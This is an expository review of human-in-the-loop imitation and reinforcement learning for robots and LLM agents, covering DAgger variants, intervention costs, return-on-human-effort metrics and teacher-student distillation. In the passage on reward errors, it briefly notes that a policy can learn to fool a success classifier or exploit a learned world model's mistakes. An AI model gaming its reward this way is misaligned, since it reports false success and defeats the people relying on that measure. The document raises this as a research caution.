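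### Three robots and a card game

Hoque and colleagues recorded several of these counts at once in a user study of ThriftyDAgger, the gate that requests help in novel or risky states. Ten people aged 18 to 37 each supervised three simulated robots that were threading rings over cylinders, using each of four methods for 350 time steps, in random order. With three of the methods, they played Concentration, a game of matching face-down cards, until a chime called them to a robot. With HG-DAgger they had no game, because they had to watch all three robots and decide for themselves when to step in.

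| Average per participant | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198.0 | 234.1 | 219.5 | 179.4 |
| Seconds controlling a robot | 532.6 | 448.0 | 415.3 | 365.4 |
| Seconds in the whole session | 792.8 | 613.0 | 609.6 | 625.5 |
| Tasks the robots completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | No game | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |

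Whether HG-DAgger or LazyDAgger takes less human effort depends on how effort is measured. The robots completed 5.1 tasks with either method, and HG-DAgger took 10% fewer human actions. But participants spent 28% more time controlling robots with HG-DAgger, and they had to keep watching between interventions. HG-DAgger therefore occupied them for 793 seconds, while LazyDAgger occupied them for 415 seconds and let them spend the rest of the time on the card game.

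Part of this gap arose because the HG-DAgger simulator had to draw all three robots at once, which slowed the sessions down. Participants spent almost the same share of each session in control, at 67% for HG-DAgger and 68% for LazyDAgger. But even if both sessions had lasted 610 seconds, HG-DAgger would have occupied its participants the whole time, because they had to watch the robots when they weren't controlling them.

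ThriftyDAgger did best on nearly every measure. With it, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with LazyDAgger, and participants found 58% more pairs, partly because they had more free time (about 260 seconds compared with 194). SafeDAgger interrupted people more than twice as often as LazyDAgger, but with both methods they found roughly one pair for every 9 seconds of free time. The interruptions don't seem to have slowed the card game much beyond the time they took up, but they did annoy people. Participants rated SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger as more frustrating and mentally demanding than the other two, and felt that SafeDAgger kept asking for help in very similar states.

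Ten people is a small sample, but each of them tried every method, and the difference between 9.2 and 5.1 completed tasks is large compared with the reported spread of about 2. The bigger problem is that the result may not apply to real work. Sessions lasted ten to thirteen minutes, too short to show much about boredom over a full shift. The simulator also waits for the person's next key press, so a slow reaction does no damage, whereas a real robot might drop the ring. Finally, the study measured what people and robots accomplished together during a session, not how well a policy performed after training on the answers.

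### The price of switching

In the LazyDAgger paper, Hoque and colleagues calculated how long a switch must take before LazyDAgger's fewer, longer takeovers create a lower burden than SafeDAgger's. They measured the length of a switch (L) in actions' worth of time and defined burden as switching time plus human actions. The cutoff was 0 for the simulated HalfCheetah robot, 4.3 for Walker2D, 7.6 for Ant and 1.5 for simulated cloth-smoothing.

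Walking robots act many times a second. At 20 actions a second, a switch that takes as long as 7.6 actions lasts 0.38 seconds, and a person busy with something else will usually need longer than that just to look up. On a task where each action is a slow, deliberate movement, the same 7.6 actions could take half a minute.

They also ran a trial with a real robot arm and a human supervisor. The robot had to smooth a crumpled cloth, line up its corners and fold it into a triangle, and the person helped by clicking where to pick up the cloth and where to pull it. The policy had learned from 20 demonstrations and did not learn any further, so the trial tested only the rules for asking and handing back. Over ten attempts with each rule, SafeDAgger used 34 human actions and 53 switches, while LazyDAgger used 43 actions and 21 switches. The burdens are equal when

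53L + 34 = 21L + 43

which gives an L of about 0.28. If a switch takes as long as one action, SafeDAgger's burden is 87 and LazyDAgger's is 64. If it takes as long as five, they are 299 and 148.

SafeDAgger's lower action count is also misleading because the robot finished only 2 of its 10 folds, compared with 8 for LazyDAgger. SafeDAgger needed 17 human actions per finished fold, and LazyDAgger needed about 5. SafeDAgger tended to take control back before the person got the cloth past the difficult part. The trial is small. Hoque and colleagues also did not time how long a person takes to switch, so the analysis gives the value L must exceed but not its actual value.

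### Labels without control

Time and switches don't matter if the answers are wrong. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) tested how well people can give the labels that DAgger needs. Ten Berkeley students, who knew robotics but not the methods being compared, taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster of four.

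Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations and labelled 40 runs by the learned policy, in two rounds of 20. Some did the labelling first, and others did the demonstrations first. To label a run, they watched a video of it at half speed and used a mouse to show how the arm should have moved. An overlay showed the size of the movement they were indicating.

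For each student, one neural network was trained on the 60 demonstrations and another, using DAgger, on the first 20 demonstrations plus the labelled runs. Each network was tested on 30 arrangements. The demonstration-only networks succeeded about 60% of the time and the DAgger networks about 40%. DAgger did worse even though labelling a run at half speed takes at least twice as long as the run itself.

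To find out why, Laskey and colleagues had five of the students give five more demonstrations each and then try to reproduce their movements with the labelling tool. The correlation between movement and label was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it. Since the students were labelling their own demonstrations, the strange situations that a bad policy gets into can't explain the mismatch. Like the forest drone's pilot, they had trouble specifying a movement without making it, and the overlay didn't solve the problem.

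Laskey and colleagues also suspected that DAgger had made the behavior harder for the network to learn. A poor policy often pushed the arm into places where it had to back out or turn sharply, which the demonstrations rarely required. On held-out data of the same kind as its training data, the DAgger network's extension error was 3.4 mm, compared with 2.1 mm for the demonstration network. This fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it, because inconsistent labels would also raise the error.

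In simulations, a program acted as the expert, which avoided the problems of relying on a human. A robot had to reach a goal while avoiding penalty squares on 100 randomly generated 15 by 15 grids. With a linear policy, DAgger did better than learning from demonstrations, though neither matched the expert. With decision trees up to 100 levels deep, which could represent the expert's policy, both methods reached the expert's performance at the same rate. This held when each label had a 30% chance of being random, although both methods then needed more data.

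DAgger's advantage therefore shrank once the policy was flexible enough, much as in the easy kind of problem that Spencer and colleagues describe. But the robot in the grid world slipped to a wrong neighbouring square on 16% of its moves, which favours demonstrations because the expert's own runs already contained recoveries, much like the noisy demonstrations in DART. In a task where the expert rarely slips, a flexible policy might still need help recovering from its mistakes.

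Extra labels can even keep an overly simple policy wrong forever. Laskey and colleagues proved this with a three-step problem in which the policy must always go left or always go right. The expert goes left three times, but on a quarter of runs the first move slips onto a right-hand branch, where the correct next moves are both right. The learner picks whichever direction has more labels, so it picks right if more than three quarters of the initial demonstrations happen to slip. Each of its own runs then enters the right-hand branch and adds one "left" label and two "right" labels, so "right" keeps its majority.

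The chance of this failure is 25% after one initial demonstration, 1.6% after five and 0.04% after ten. This doesn't contradict DAgger's guarantee, which compares the learner with the best policy on the states the learner visited, and "always right" is the best policy on that branch. A policy that can act differently in different states avoids the problem.

The study with students is a better reason for caution about DAgger, even though it covers only one task and ten people. None of the participants corrected the robot while it was moving, so the study is not evidence against takeovers.

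### Return on human effort

When a hundred robots share ten people, the system must also choose which robots get help. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) ranks all the robots at every step and assigns free people to the robots with the highest priority. Each person then stays with their robot for a minimum time, which limits switching.

In the recommended ranking, robots that can't continue, for example because they have fallen over, come first, followed by robots that are uncertain what to do and then those likely to get stuck soon. At the start of training, however, the system leaves stuck robots where they are, because a poor policy would soon get them stuck again. People's time is better used teaching the robots that are still moving.

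To compare rankings, they introduced the return on human effort. For M people and N robots, it is the average over runs of

(M/N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero if nobody helps. In the experiments, each completed task earned a reward of 1, and human time was measured in hundreds of steps. If two people help four robots for 400 steps in total and the robots complete 30 tasks, the return is (2/4) × 30/(1 + 4) = 3.

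In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, the recommended ranking achieved a return up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. In one alternative, supervisors only reset stuck robots, so to compensate it received extra demonstration data equal to the average human time used under the recommended ranking. It still did worse, partly because its supervisors had to keep resetting robots that ran a poor policy. Answers given during the robots' own runs were therefore more useful here than a similar amount of demonstration data.

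The supervisors in these simulations were trained networks, which always act the same way in the same state. When two people worked over the internet to help four real robot arms push a cube, the recommended ranking was only slightly ahead in three 250-step trials. Hoque and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a worse signal with human teachers because they may choose either of two equally good pushes.

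This measure also leaves out much of the human work. The Fleet-DAgger model assumes that people move between robots instantly and always know what is going on, so the return doesn't include the burden of switching, which the LazyDAgger analysis tried to measure. *Fleet Supervisor Allocation* (Akcin, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that copes with unreliable network connections and raised the return by up to 3.37 times, again with 100 simulated robots. A higher return still doesn't establish that the work was easier for people.

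For the Reward-DAgger experiments, Li and colleagues used a simpler version that counts episodes:

return on human effort = success rate / (1 + share of episodes with help)

A robot that succeeds in every episode, but needs the expert's help each time, has a return of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. A robot that succeeds in half its episodes without any help has the same return, 0.5/(1 + 0) = 0.5. A hospital that needs every delivery to arrive would want the first robot, while someone with no time to supervise would want the second.

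The formula also counts a two-second nudge the same as a ten-minute takeover. The denominator never exceeds 2, however much help the robot gets, so human effort can at most halve the score.

The score can fall while the policy improves. This happened to Reward-DAgger on the block-stacking task, where the return ended at 0.643, slightly below its starting value. With 20 test runs, a return of 0.643 is possible only if the robot and expert together succeeded in 18 runs and help was requested in 8. The policy finished 16 of the 20 runs by itself, so at least 4 of the 8 requests came in runs that needed no help. A lower return can therefore mean that the gate triggers requests too readily. Separately reporting the success rates with and without help, the share of episodes with help, and the minutes of human time would make this much easier to see.

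### Less work per answer

Another way to reduce effort is to make the questions quicker to answer. In *ASKDAGGER*, Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025) have the robot show its plan to the teacher when it is uncertain. They tested this on an arm that puts coloured bolts into a model engine. Given an instruction such as "Insert the red bolt at location number 3", the robot marks on a camera image where it will pick up a bolt and where it will put it.

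If the plan is right, the teacher approves it, and it becomes a training example without further work. If the robot was told to do something else but plans to put the yellow bolt into location 5, the teacher can relabel the plan as a correct response to "put the yellow bolt into location 5". The teacher then clicks on the right bolt and location for the original instruction, so the mistake produces two training examples.

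Whether showing the teacher the plan saves time depends on how often the plan is right. Suppose checking a plan takes 2 seconds and giving a correction takes 10. Answering 100 questions without seeing plans takes the teacher 1,000 seconds. If the teacher sees the plans and 60 are right, the total is 600 seconds, with 200 for checking and 400 for correcting. If only 10 are right, the total is 1,100 seconds. With these times, showing plans saves time only if more than 20% of them are right, though the relabelled mistakes may be valuable enough to justify extra work.

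On the engine task, most of the later training examples came from approvals. In simulated tabletop tasks, the method matched or outperformed SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger after 300 training examples and used far fewer corrections. It also did better with objects that the training instructions never mentioned, because some of the relabelled mistakes involved them.

The method also adjusts its own uncertainty threshold to catch a chosen share of the robot's mistakes. The method has to ask some questions at random to learn about mistakes the robot makes confidently. With a target of 90% and random questions asked 20% of the time, the threshold needs to catch 87.5% of mistakes, because random questions catch a fifth of the remaining 12.5%. However, the teacher keeps getting random questions even after the robot has become very good.

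Showing a teacher the robot's plan for approval works for choices like which bolt to pick up, but nobody could approve 20 small arm movements a second. Luijkx and colleagues say that the effect on teaching effort depends on the task and the interface, and that studies with participants are still needed to assess mental load. Such studies should also check how often a tired teacher approves a wrong plan, since that plan would go straight into the training data.

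*TANDEM* (Sahoo, Ji and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces the work of recording full demonstrations. A planning program moves objects around, and a person controls the robot only for the stages the planner can't do. A vision-language model identifies those stages from the instruction and a camera image. In one task, the planner puts three bread rolls on a plate and the person covers them with a cloth. The recording contains the whole task, so a single policy can learn all of it.

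With 524 seconds of human control on this task, the team collected 40 demonstrations, 2.9 times the 14 collected when the person did everything. Policies trained on the larger set succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 30% for the smaller set. With about 1,047 seconds, the success rates were 75% and 65%, a gap that could easily be chance with 20 test runs per policy.

The shared demonstrations seem about as useful as fully human ones, since 20 of them gave 45% success and 21 fully human ones gave 50%. The advantage therefore comes from quantity, and it depends on how much of the task the planner can do. Sahoo and colleagues measured the 2.9 figure on only one task, and it covers only the time spent controlling the robot. Their first 20 successful demonstrations of this task took 31 attempts, and somebody presumably had to reset the table after each failure.

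Queries are harder to justify when demonstrations take less human time. If that time falls by a factor of 2.9, a cost ratio C of 3 rises to almost 9. Answers as valuable as those in the clutter experiment, worth at least 2.8 demonstrated pairs each, would roughly break even when C is 3 but might fall far short when it is almost 9. Where a planner can do most of a task, a team may therefore gain more by splitting the demonstrations between people and the planner than by asking people about the policy's mistakes.

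## Experiments that draw more learning from each human answer

A takeover gives the learner actions to copy and also shows that the person disliked what the robot was doing. Expert Intervention Learning used this second kind of information in a supervised loss. Several newer methods treat the person's answer as evidence about the goal and let the robot work out how to reach it, mostly by practice. Most of them use reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards actions that lead to more reward. The person can then give fewer or less skilful answers, but the robot usually has to make many more attempts.

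### A takeover as a penalty

Imagine a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, when it should have slowed down much earlier. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, avoided this by turning the decision to step in into the reward:

reward = −1 for the last step before a takeover, 0 for every other step

All the recorded steps, including the person's, go into the dataset. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then learns Q(s, a), the expected sum of future rewards after action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the action just before a takeover has a value of −1. An action three steps earlier that makes the same takeover inevitable has a value of −0.9³, or about −0.73. If slowing down at that point avoids the takeover, its value is 0, so the policy learns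 to slow down even if no driver demonstrated it.

In simulation, trained networks acted as the experts, and some of them were deliberately bad. The tasks were turning a pen with a robot hand and making two robots walk or hop. The table shows scores scaled so that a reference expert gets 100.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | About 90 | 88 | 73 | 78 |
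| Pen | About 10 | 64 | 29 | 9 |
| Walker2D | About 110 | 109 | 54 | 58 |
| Walker2D | About 20 | 103 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopper | About 110 | 109 | 80 | 71 |
| Hopper | About 15 | 108 | 25 | 20 |

With the weakest experts, both imitation methods did worse than behaviour cloning, which scored 54, 44 and 65 on the three tasks. RLIF far outperformed the experts it learned from.

However, these experts acted badly but could still judge well when to step in, because they used a separate value function that could be much better than their own policy. They took over with a probability of about 0.95 whenever this function rated their action clearly above the robot's. When takeovers were random instead, RLIF's average score on the pen task fell from 78 to 35, below that of behaviour cloning. RLIF also did worse when the value function was less accurate. It therefore needs experts who time their takeovers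 more reliably, even if they are less skilled at controlling the robot.

Luo and colleagues proved a bound that makes the same point:

shortfall ≤ min(expert's shortfall, judge's shortfall) + δε/(1 − γ)

The judge is the policy that corresponds to the value function, δ is how much worse the robot's action must be before the expert steps in, and ε is a rate of disagreement. The factor 1/(1 − γ) stands in for the task's length. The matching bound for DAgger replaces the minimum with the expert's shortfall alone. The proof assumes the expert's own behaviour would never trigger a takeover.

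A person supervised two tasks on a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and succeeded every time after six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets. It unfolded a cloth 95% of the time after seven rounds. The person's timing in stepping in was evidently good enough for these short tasks, but the supervisor also has to step in when the robot stands still, since it may otherwise avoid every penalty.

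### Corrections combined with a reward for success

HIL-SERL, which the same Berkeley group described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), rewards the robot for finishing the task. The operator first spends about five minutes collecting examples, typically 200 data points of success and 1,000 of failure. These are used to train a classifier that gives a reward of 1 when the camera images look like success and 0 otherwise. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations and watches the robot practise, taking over with a hand-held controller when necessary.

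The update moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the current policy would take there. The policy shifts towards actions with high Q, with a bonus for keeping some randomness. Half of each training batch comes from demonstrations and corrections, and half from the robot's practice, which also includes the corrections. The system keeps a human action only to the extent that it leads to success. The discount also favours speed: with γ at 0.99, success after 50 steps is worth 0.61 and success after 100 steps only 0.37.

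The tasks included seating a memory module in a motherboard, assembling parts of an IKEA shelf and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours of robot time on most tasks and six hours on the hardest, fitting a timing belt. Every final HIL-SERL policy succeeded in all of its test trials, usually 100 per task. The imitation policies had an average success rate of 49.7% and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL.

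The comparison is unusually fair to imitation learning. On ten of the twelve individual tasks, the baseline was HG-DAgger, with the same number of episodes and a similar number of interventions, so the operator spent a similar amount of time watching. Its success rate averaged 54.2% on those tasks. On the other two, where takeovers were impractical, the baseline was behaviour cloning with 50 or 200 demonstrations, which succeeded 8% and 46% of the time.

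Corrections mattered most on the precise tasks. With 200 demonstrations and practice but no corrections, the robot seated the memory module in 48% of trials and never assembled a car dashboard, although it flipped an object in a pan every time. Without demonstrations or corrections, it failed at all three tasks.

Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because the learner then overestimates the value of the states before the takeover and training can become unstable. Their experiments didn't vary the surroundings much, and the learner started from scratch on each new task.

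### Practice for a large pretrained policy

The robotics company Physical Intelligence applied a similar idea to a vision-language-action model. The company points out that copying the robot's own runs would teach it to repeat its mistakes, so the learner needs some way to tell good behaviour from bad. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called RECAP, which learns from demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts.

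A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Each step costs 1 and a failure costs a large extra amount, so a value function V can learn to predict, for successful runs, minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action measures whether the next N steps went better than expected:

A = (sum of rewards over N steps) + V(state after N steps) − V(current state)

Suppose V predicts that the robot needs 100 more steps. If V predicts 40 more after the robot has taken 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 40 + 100 = 10, because the robot has saved 10 steps. If V predicts 70 more instead, the advantage is −20.

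The system labels each action "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold set for the task, and "negative" otherwise. The policy trains on all the data by ordinary imitation, with this label as an additional input, so bad attempts remain useful as examples of the negative label. The policy normally runs with the label set to "positive". Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value function predicts, which is sensible only if people correct the robot well.

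The model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. To improve at assembling cardboard boxes, it went through two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human interventions. At five minutes each, these 1,920 attempts would take 160 hours of robot time. The number of boxes finished per hour first dropped and then doubled. For making espresso and folding varied laundry, the full method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations.

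It is unclear how much of this came from the corrections, because the robot could improve without them. After two rounds of 300 attempts each with no corrections, it successfully folded about 50% more T-shirts and shorts per hour. In a stricter test that required the collar to face up, it reached 97% success after two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections. Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and find new solutions. They argue that operators are inconsistent and can't teach subtle improvements such as speed.

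Physical Intelligence has since tried to spread these gains across tasks. Its *π0.7* (2026) presents one general model that performs as well as specialists fine-tuned for many individual tasks. If that holds widely, a correction collected for one task might be worth the effort partly because it helps with others. Another follow-up, *RL Token* (2026), leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small policy on top of it, so practice takes much less computation.

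### Learning which parts of a correction to trust

When a person guides a robot arm to a socket, they may always lower it by the same amount but turn the wrist differently each time. Copying every joint movement equally would make the robot imitate these arbitrary differences. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a correction model to predict both how a person would change the large policy's proposed action and how consistent people are along each dimension of the action.

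A small policy then adjusts the proposal to increase Q, while staying fairly close to both the proposal and the predicted correction. The distance from the correction is

ρ = average over dimensions of (action − predicted correction)²/σ²

where σ is the predicted spread of human corrections along that dimension. Training penalises the policy when ρ exceeds 0.3. Suppose σ is 0.1 for height and 0.4 for wrist rotation. A deviation of 0.1 in both gives (1 + 0.0625)/2 = 0.53, which is too much. A deviation of 0.05 in height and 0.2 in rotation gives 0.25, which is acceptable. The policy can therefore search for a better wrist angle while keeping close to the height that people agree on.

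Real corrections for plugging in a phone charger varied about three times as much in the most variable joint as in the most consistent one. Replacing the separate limits with a single limit for all dimensions did not change final success on this task, but it made the policy much worse at hanging up a snack packet.

Every method that practised had 90 robot episodes per real task. BEE used 20 of the 90 for corrections collected in advance and 70 for practice with a person ready to take over. The simulated bowl task had 45 episodes. The table shows success over 60 trials per task, with the share of training steps under human control in brackets. DSRL also steers a large policy without changing it, but practises without human corrections.

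| Task | Starting policy | RL Token | DSRL | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone charger | 90% | 58% (22.5%) | 93% | 100% (12.2%) |
| Hang up a snack packet | 0% | 22% (62.1%) | 13% | 85% (17.0%) |
| Align a cloth | 37% | 73% (85.3%) | 32% | 90% (65.3%) |
| Place a bowl, simulated | 28% | 77% (26.2%) | 30% | 90% (27.4%) |

The gains are large, but the total human input isn't tiny. The starting policies had already learned from 200 to 900 demonstrations per task, and a person controlled the robot for almost two thirds of the steps in the cloth training. The RL Token results come from Zhao and colleagues' own implementation, because no public code existed. That implementation reached 97% on the charger with about three times as much data.

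The BEE experiments included a comparison with DAgger only on the charger task, where DAgger reduced success from 90% to 63% with the same total budget. This was a hard test for DAgger because imitation could lower the policy's already high success rate much more than raise it. No method received 90 extra full demonstrations, so the experiments don't show whether practice was the better use of the operator's time.

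HIL-SERL failed completely on the two BEE tasks where it was tried, the snack and the bowl, with the operator in control for over 90% of the steps. This is compatible with its perfect scores in the 2024 experiments, where attempts often took about ten seconds, so 1.5 hours of training could include several hundred. BEE's real tasks lasted 30 to 60 seconds and allowed only 70 practice episodes, and HIL-SERL had to learn its policy without the large model's existing skills.

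### A rule inferred from a few takeovers

OopsieRecover tries to get by without practice or retraining. In Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, the person takes over, fixes the mistake and describes the correction in words, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model uses this description, the images and the movements before and after the takeover to write a rule in the form

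cost = gate × (correction cost + λ × task cost)

The gate is 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise. The correction cost measures the mistake, the task cost keeps the robot working towards its goal, and λ balances the two. The system represents the relevant objects as sets of points in space, so the same rule can apply to a different mug or kitchen.

Each proposed rule is tested on the recorded takeovers. The average score, the gate times the correction cost, should be higher just before the takeover than during the correction, and the rule should have triggered before the person stepped in. If a rule fails either check, the vision-language model revises it, up to a fixed number of times.

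When a rule triggers on a new run, the unchanged robot policy proposes several action sequences. The system predicts how each one would move the objects and picks the one with the lowest correction cost. Suppose the mug must stay at least 5 cm from the coffee machine, and three proposals would leave gaps of 1, 3 and 6 cm. If the correction cost is the number of centimeters short of 5, the costs are 4, 2 and 0, so the robot carries out the third proposal.

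With three to six corrections per task on a real arm, the robot completed 61.0% of the task stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the best alternative. The lead was statistically clear when the robot started where the correction had taken place and in new scenes, but not when only the objects had moved. On a simulated coffee-mug task, the success rate reached 84% after eight corrections, compared with 28% for HG-DAgger. The paper is inconsistent about whether HG-DAgger received a similar number of corrections or about three times as many.

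HG-DAgger is a weak baseline here because it couldn't use the verbal descriptions, and fine-tuning a large model on so few corrections can easily make it overfit. Still, the system does seem able to reuse a correction. In another test, it learned from a single takeover to avoid a coffee machine's steam handle. The researchers then steered the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, and the learned rule prevented a collision every time. That result would still be fairly plausible if the true failure rate were 20%.

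The method only handles corrections to positions and movements, so it has no direct way to represent "press harder". It also can't help if none of the proposed sequences is good. In simulation, the system predicted the results of each proposed sequence with the simulator's own physics, an advantage that no real robot has.

### Comparisons and selective questions

When the person only compares two attempts, the reward model usually gives each attempt a score R and assumes that

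probability of preferring A to B = 1/(1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model gives the person about a 73% chance of choosing A. If they choose B, training moves the two scores closer together.

In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained Atari-playing agents on demonstrations, then refined them with human preferences. Starting with demonstrations makes sense because an untrained agent plays so badly that choosing between two of its attempts reveals little about good play. The reward model learned from these preferences also has a problem much like the one DAgger was designed for. Comparisons between early attempts may not cover what the agent does later, so the person has to keep answering as the agent improves.

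Practice can also guide when to query the human. Reward-DAgger's gate depends on progress within a single run, whereas SPARQ, from *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025), triggers a query when learning stalls. This happens if performance has dropped by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. A waiting period follows each query, and the number of queries can't exceed a fixed budget. The human responds with a corrective action rather than a comparison.

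On a simulated cube-picking task, SPARQ reached 100% success with 13.2% of the allowed queries. Asking all the time also reached 100% but used 26.6%, and asking at random reached 100% with 12.6%. Learning without help reached 61%. The experiment shows that about half the queries made by asking all the time were unnecessary, but not that SPARQ chooses when to ask better than random selection does. Muraleedharan and Anamika acknowledge that the task was simple enough for many different query times to work equally well.

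### Paying with robot trials

Replacing human answers with practice seems to work best in a simulator, where attempts take few resources and the program can detect whether the robot has succeeded. In *From Imitation to Refinement*, Ankile, Simeonov and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated arm to attach a table leg. Behaviour cloning levelled off at about 80% success even with 100,000 demonstrations, while a DAgger-style method reached 90% with about 2,000. Reinforcement learning reached 98% after starting from 50 demonstrations.

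Part of that gain came from faster reactions. The cloned policy chose eight actions at a time, while the small policy trained by practice could correct each one. The small policy also received the exact positions of all the parts. To use the result on a real robot, Ankile and colleagues had to build a simulated copy of the task, train a camera-based policy on the simulated runs and add 10 to 40 real demonstrations.

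On a physical robot, somebody has to judge each attempt and reset the setup afterwards unless the team automates both. If that took one minute for each of RECAP's 1,920 box-assembly attempts, the total would be 32 hours. A yes-or-no judgement takes less skill than a correction, but a count of corrections omits the time spent judging and resetting. HIL-SERL's classifier removes the need for a person to judge each attempt, but an operator still watches the robot practise.

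Errors in the reward can also undo the savings. HIL-SERL's classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate, but they check every image, so even a low error rate can produce a false success. If a classifier wrongly reports success on 1% of the images from a failed attempt, and the errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 images. The policy can then learn to produce images that the classifier mislabels as successes. The HIL-SERL team collected extra examples of such errors where necessary. Gao and colleagues warn that a policy that practices in a learned model of the world may similarly exploit the model's mistakes.

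During practice, the robot also tries actions that nobody has approved. HIL-SERL used a controller that limited how hard the arm could push, and an operator could step in. These safeguards may be enough when the arm is handling a memory module, but not for a car in traffic or a robot carrying boiling water. Gao and colleagues recommend reporting the number of physical interactions, the rate of human intervention and the number of safety incidents alongside success. With those figures, a team could see whether saving 50 corrections had required 50 extra attempts or 5,000, and how many of those attempts had caused damage.

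## Experiments with a language model as the teacher

Small language models cost less to run than large ones, so developers often train a small model to copy a large one. The large model is the expert. Researchers in this area call it the teacher, and they call the small model the student. Many of these models work as agents that act in turns. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning and a tool call, such as a command to search a folder, and gets back the result.

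The state is the whole history of the run, so a mistake stays in the student's input until the run ends. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting drift from the teacher in agents that fix software bugs. From about the tenth turn, the students' histories increasingly diverged from the teacher's, even though they had learned from its demonstrations.

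In these experiments, a language model replaces the human teacher. It can label every state in thousands of runs, but its answers can be wrong. Researchers measure its use by counting calls or tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

### A label for every turn

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* uses the mixed form of DAgger, in which the teacher labels every turn and controls each turn with probability β. The student learns to reproduce each label from the history up to that turn. If the student opens the wrong file at turn 6, that file stays in the history, and the teacher's label for turn 7 might be a search for the right one.

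Training took five rounds of 512 tasks each, with β at 1, then 0.8, then 0.6 for the last three rounds, so the teacher controlled at least 60% of the turns on average. With β at 0.6, the student has only a 1% chance of controlling any given five turns in a row, so the data include few of the situations it reaches after many turns alone. In a second version, the student controlled up to the first 40 turns and the teacher finished the run.

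Each task is a real software issue from GitHub, and the agent solves it if its changes to the code, called a patch, pass the project's tests. The training tasks were 2,338 issues from a collection called SWE-Gym. The tests used 100 other SWE-Gym issues and 466 from SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark. The teacher had 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the students had 4 or 8 billion. There were three baselines:

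- Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning on the teacher's full runs, in this case the 684 that passed the tests.
- GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the student attempts each task several times and learns to favour what it did in the more successful attempts.
- In on-policy distillation, the student acts alone, and training moves the probability of each token it wrote towards the probability the teacher would have given it.

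| Method | 4B, SWE-Gym | 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 8B, SWE-Gym | 8B, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 11.2% | 2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 8% | 11.6% | 4% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15% | 22.9% | 12% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 16% | 23.4% | 16% | 26.2% |
| DAgger, mixed turns | 17% | 27.3% | 19% | 29.8% |
| DAgger, teacher finishes | 16% | 24.5% | 17% | 27.3% |

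DAgger with mixed turns did best in every column, but its lead over on-policy distillation isn't conclusive. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved about 18 more tasks than distillation with the 4B student and 17 more with the 8B student. The standard error of each difference is about 3 points, or somewhat less because both methods were tested on the same tasks. GRPO had only 293 training tasks, so its poor results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

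The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more useful for judging how many queries DAgger needs. For supervised fine-tuning, the teacher attempted all 2,338 training tasks and produced 684 successful demonstrations. DAgger used 2,560 runs with a teacher label at every turn, so if the runs were about equally long, the two methods needed about the same number of teacher calls. DAgger could keep more of the teacher's answers because it discarded only runs that didn't end in a valid patch. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of training samples, the 4B student still solved more of a 100-task subset after DAgger (26%) than after supervised fine-tuning (19%).

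Much of the improvement over the untrained student came from submitting a patch more often, which is unrelated to drift. Before training, the 4B student submitted a patch on only 52% of tasks, and every method with a teacher raised this to about 98%. DAgger's further gain came from submitting correct patches more often.

### Letting the teacher finish the run

Lauffer and colleagues also had the teacher finish runs that the student had started, taking over at a random turn among the first 30. They kept only runs that passed the tests and trained only on the teacher's turns. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on 961 of these corrected runs plus 961 full demonstrations scored 39.0% on SWE-bench Verified, 4.6 points higher than with 2,000 full demonstrations and 3 points higher than with 3,000. The teacher controlled only part of each corrected run, so comparing by teacher turns instead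 of runs would probably favour corrections even more.

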